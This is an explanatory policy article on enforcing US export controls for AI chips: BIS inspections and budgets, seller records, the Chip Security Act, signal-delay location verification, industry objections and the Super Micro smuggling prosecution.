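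Arranging a date also gives the buyer some warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can hide problems before the inspectors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal background, but this argument doesn't depend on legal expertise.

Even a surprise visit produces findings that soon go out of date. If an officer counts 1,000 servers in Johor on 3 June, the owner could ship them the following week. Counting the servers also doesn't show who is logging in to them, and the November rule on remote access depends on that.

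### About 135 checks per officer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its own export control officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That works out to about 135 checks per officer, or two or three a week, including the travel and paperwork for each.

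Other US officials did the remaining checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed checks on firearms exports. Staff from another part of Commerce carried out some of these, and the GAO found that BIS had not given them guidance on qualifications.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. A pre-licence visit could have caught cases like the two H200 buyers whose registered addresses turned out to be empty offices.

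BIS has grown since then and wants to grow much faster. Kessler (2026) gave Congress the enforcement unit's figures in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the figures for the whole bureau.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
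| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Whole bureau's budget | $235 million | $450 million |

The right-hand column shows what the president requested, but Congress decides what BIS gets. The request also includes 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler, who runs BIS, said that its agents have more cases and leads than they can handle and that the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". At the 2025 rate per officer, 65 officers would make almost 8,800 checks a year. That would be a big improvement, but those checks would cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to chemicals.

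More officers won't help much if BIS checks the wrong shipments or doesn't act on the results. The inspector general's auditors found both problems in checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand. One reviewed transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. BIS inspected less than 1 percent of exported items.

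Of the 676 checks, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Specialists had opened no investigative lead for seven of the unfavourable checks. In 15 of the unverified checks, the company never went on the watch list, and in another 19 it went on only after the auditors asked. One buyer had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive goods. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

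These were exceptionally busy years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the workload can't be the whole explanation, because the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had found the same lack of procedures in 2020. The audit does not cover AI chips. BIS agreed with four of the auditors' six recommendations.

### What a seller can see

A manufacturer can often learn more about a machine than an inspector can, because customers come back for parts and repairs. If a buyer in Malaysia receives a server and a company in Shenzhen later asks for a replacement part for it, the manufacturer can use the serial number and its sales records to trace the server to the original buyer. It can then refuse the repair, ask that buyer for an explanation and stop selling to them.

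US law requires only some of this:

| What the seller can do | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|
| Keep records of the sale | Yes, for five years, but exporters don't have to maintain a register of serial numbers |
| Restrict resale in the contract | Partly. For most controlled goods, the invoice must state that they are only for the named country and end user unless US rules allow otherwise. Stronger terms are voluntary |
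| Keep a "no sell" list | No, although a seller may not ignore red flags or knowingly supply a violator |
| Refuse to repair a machine that turns up elsewhere | Yes, if the seller knows of a violation, because General Prohibition 10 covers servicing. Otherwise the choice is the seller's |
| Track the chip's location | No general duty so far |

Individual licences can add conditions, and the November rule adds monthly reports for some sales to American-owned data centres.

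A manufacturer can lose track of its chips once other companies resell them. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell to distributors and cloud companies, so its records may show only the first buyer. If a machine is sold second-hand and never needs a repair, Nvidia may never hear of it again. Putting a company on a "no sell" list also doesn't stop another company from ordering on its behalf.

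In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement is a contract term, so its effect depends on what Nvidia does if a customer stops reporting.

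### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, introduced in May 2025, would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters and licence holders would also have had to tell Commerce if somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip, or if it was somewhere other than the place on its licence.

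The House Foreign Affairs Committee loosened the central requirement. Its March 2026 version, quoted by Rehman, gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce can choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Either periodic audits at the buyer's premises or a system in which the chip answers a signal would be enough.

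Commerce could therefore meet the requirement with inspections much like those it already makes, except that somebody would have to check every chip instead of a small sample. Faisal describes the version in the defence bill similarly, as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", goes further than either description.

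The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial in favour of the bill, says chipmakers would have to report possible diversion and Commerce would have to study further security methods. A seller like Nvidia would then have to tell the government about a suspicious repair request, rather than just treat it as a reason to be careful.

As written in March, the requirement applies to chips that move after it takes effect. A server that smugglers took to China in 2025 lacks the required mechanism, and its holders will not ask BIS for permission to move it.

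The bill's progress has been different in each chamber:

- **House.** The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, gives the result as 42 to 0. Neither mentions any opposition.
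- **Senate.** In July, senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill along with two other chip measures, according to Sen. Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval this needed on 3 December.
- **Both.** The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The House could vote on it the same week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

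On 9 December the Chip Security Act was in a defence bill that Congress was expected to pass within days, but it was not law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the sudden speed to a Senate hearing with Huang, who has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of passing. One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

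### Locating a chip by signal delay

The most demanding option in the bill is location verification by "ping". A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with an internal secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. The chip may be much closer, because routers, indirect cables and the chip's own processing all add to the delay.

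Suppose the server is in Singapore. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds was not in mainland China when it answered.

A reply after 60 milliseconds is much less useful, because the chip could be in Beijing or in Johor on a slow connection. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply or no reply doesn't show that it is somewhere else. A machine that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or disconnected for good reasons. Either result would still give BIS a reason to ask questions or send one of its few inspectors.

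The location of the servers also matters. A 1,000 km circle around Hanoi includes a large part of southern China. The Chinese border is less than 200 km from Hanoi, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Replies to several servers in different places narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every circle.

Location verification suits controls based on country, but it is poorly suited to the Entity List, which names companies. Its precision is too limited to tell nearby sites apart, and the 1,000 km circle around Singapore contains Johor, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. If an unlisted company in Johor passed its servers to Speedmatrix, the listed Megaspeed subsidiary there, the signal delay would hardly change. The signal identifies the chip, not the company that holds it or the customer who rents it.

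### Objections to tracking, and the replies

The chip industry's first objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview.

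Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. The decision doesn't fully answer the association's objection, because the bill is aimed at unwilling customers, and software that works with a customer's cooperation may not work without it.

Nvidia has objected more strongly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and back doors into chips, because hackers and hostile governments would look for them too. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan for encrypted telephones. The government would have held spare keys to the phones, and researchers found flaws in the system. Many security researchers have made the same general argument about government access to encryption.

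The argument is convincing against a remote kill switch but weaker against a chip that only signs a number and sends it back. An attacker who abused that function would learn roughly where the chip is but could not turn it off. Some risk remains, because any code that answers outside messages has to be secured, and the signing key is worth stealing. Operators of sensitive data centres also often keep their machines off the internet, so Commerce would presumably need to accept inspections there instead.

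Built-in tracking could also hurt chip sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Buyers in other countries might prefer hardware that doesn't report to the US government, too.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that ping-based verification protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. The method's limited precision partly supports this, since placing a chip within a circle 1,000 km across reveals little about a customer that already has to declare its address. But privacy also depends on who runs the servers, how often they ping the chips, and how long they keep the results.

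Supporters add that tracking would let American companies sell more, because BIS would not need to restrict whole regions if it could verify where chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) mentions "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments for more partner countries. Tracking in return for easier access would be a fair exchange for a Malaysian buyer that now needs a licence. However, this would depend on BIS relaxing its rules once the chips could be tracked, and in November it tightened them.

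Companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments endorsed the bill in June, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). They have a commercial reason to support it, since they would presumably sell the tracking service.

### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest criminal case over diverted AI servers began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that the three men conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

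On 8 December the Justice Department added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed. Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company that, according to court documents, has ties to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Prosecutors allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. He is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The three charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

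AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated diversion. When BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks earlier, it cited only a risk of diversion. Prosecutors now allege that diversion happened but have not proved it in court, and Megaspeed is not a defendant. The company has described its business as legitimate and lawful.

Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and Shao is believed to be in China, so Liaw may be the only defendant a trial can convict.

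The seller-side checks did not work well in this case. Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and prosecutors say Liaw pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". Prosecutors also say the defendants showed auditors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. Counting cabinets would not have caught that, but checking serial numbers or getting a signed reply from each chip might have. Super Micro says the men violated its policies and that it is cooperating.

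In July 2025, according to the indictment, Liaw texted Shao to suggest that he quickly order 256 servers. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, that would be about 2,000 chips. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the month before. If that order was also for Megaspeed, the list had already failed, because the order would have been in another company's name.

Cases much smaller than the $2.5 billion Super Micro case have gone further in court. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they exported or tried to export. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over 400 A100 chips sent to China and two further shipments that agents stopped.

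The published accounts don't credit a routine end-use check with uncovering the Super Micro scheme. Much of the evidence prosecutors have described came from text messages within the scheme and from the concerns of the company's own staff. TechInsights found Huawei's TSMC dies by taking apart a card, and journalists traced Aivres's exports through trade records. People outside BIS have evidently found a good deal of what is publicly known about diversion, although BIS may have found other cases that it has not made public.

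### One large fine a year

BIS says enforcement has become far tougher. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

Most of the rise in administrative penalties comes from two cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million that BIS imposed in 2025. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty is more than twice the 2025 total. Neither case involved AI servers, and both companies are large American firms with a lot to lose. The penalties are good evidence that BIS can punish such a company when it finds a violation, but they don't show that it is finding more violations. The rise in indictments from 112 to 162 is slightly better evidence that it is, though the total includes cases involving guns, drones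 and aircraft parts.

Cases are also slow, usually taking four or five years to close, according to the inspector general's auditors. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the two years the auditors examined. After four or five years, the chips involved may be two generations old.

### Paying insiders to report

If much of the evidence is inside companies, it makes sense to pay people to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Senator Mike Rounds, would reward people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A compliance employee whose boss wants a faster review could then go to BIS, with some money to offset the career risk.

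The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that it was then "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. Press accounts do not include it among the three chip measures in the December defence bill, and it does not seem to have become law.

Rewards would also bring in more tips, including bad ones, for agents who already have too many leads. The proposal therefore works best with the larger budget, which Congress has to approve separately.

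Sellers can already face heavy fines, and prison if they act wilfully. The Chip Security Act would also make it illegal for them not to report a chip that they know has moved. Foster wants to go further in the new year with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. He had not introduced the bill by mid-November. Today a diverted machine can keep running while BIS looks for it, but under his proposal it might stop being useful.
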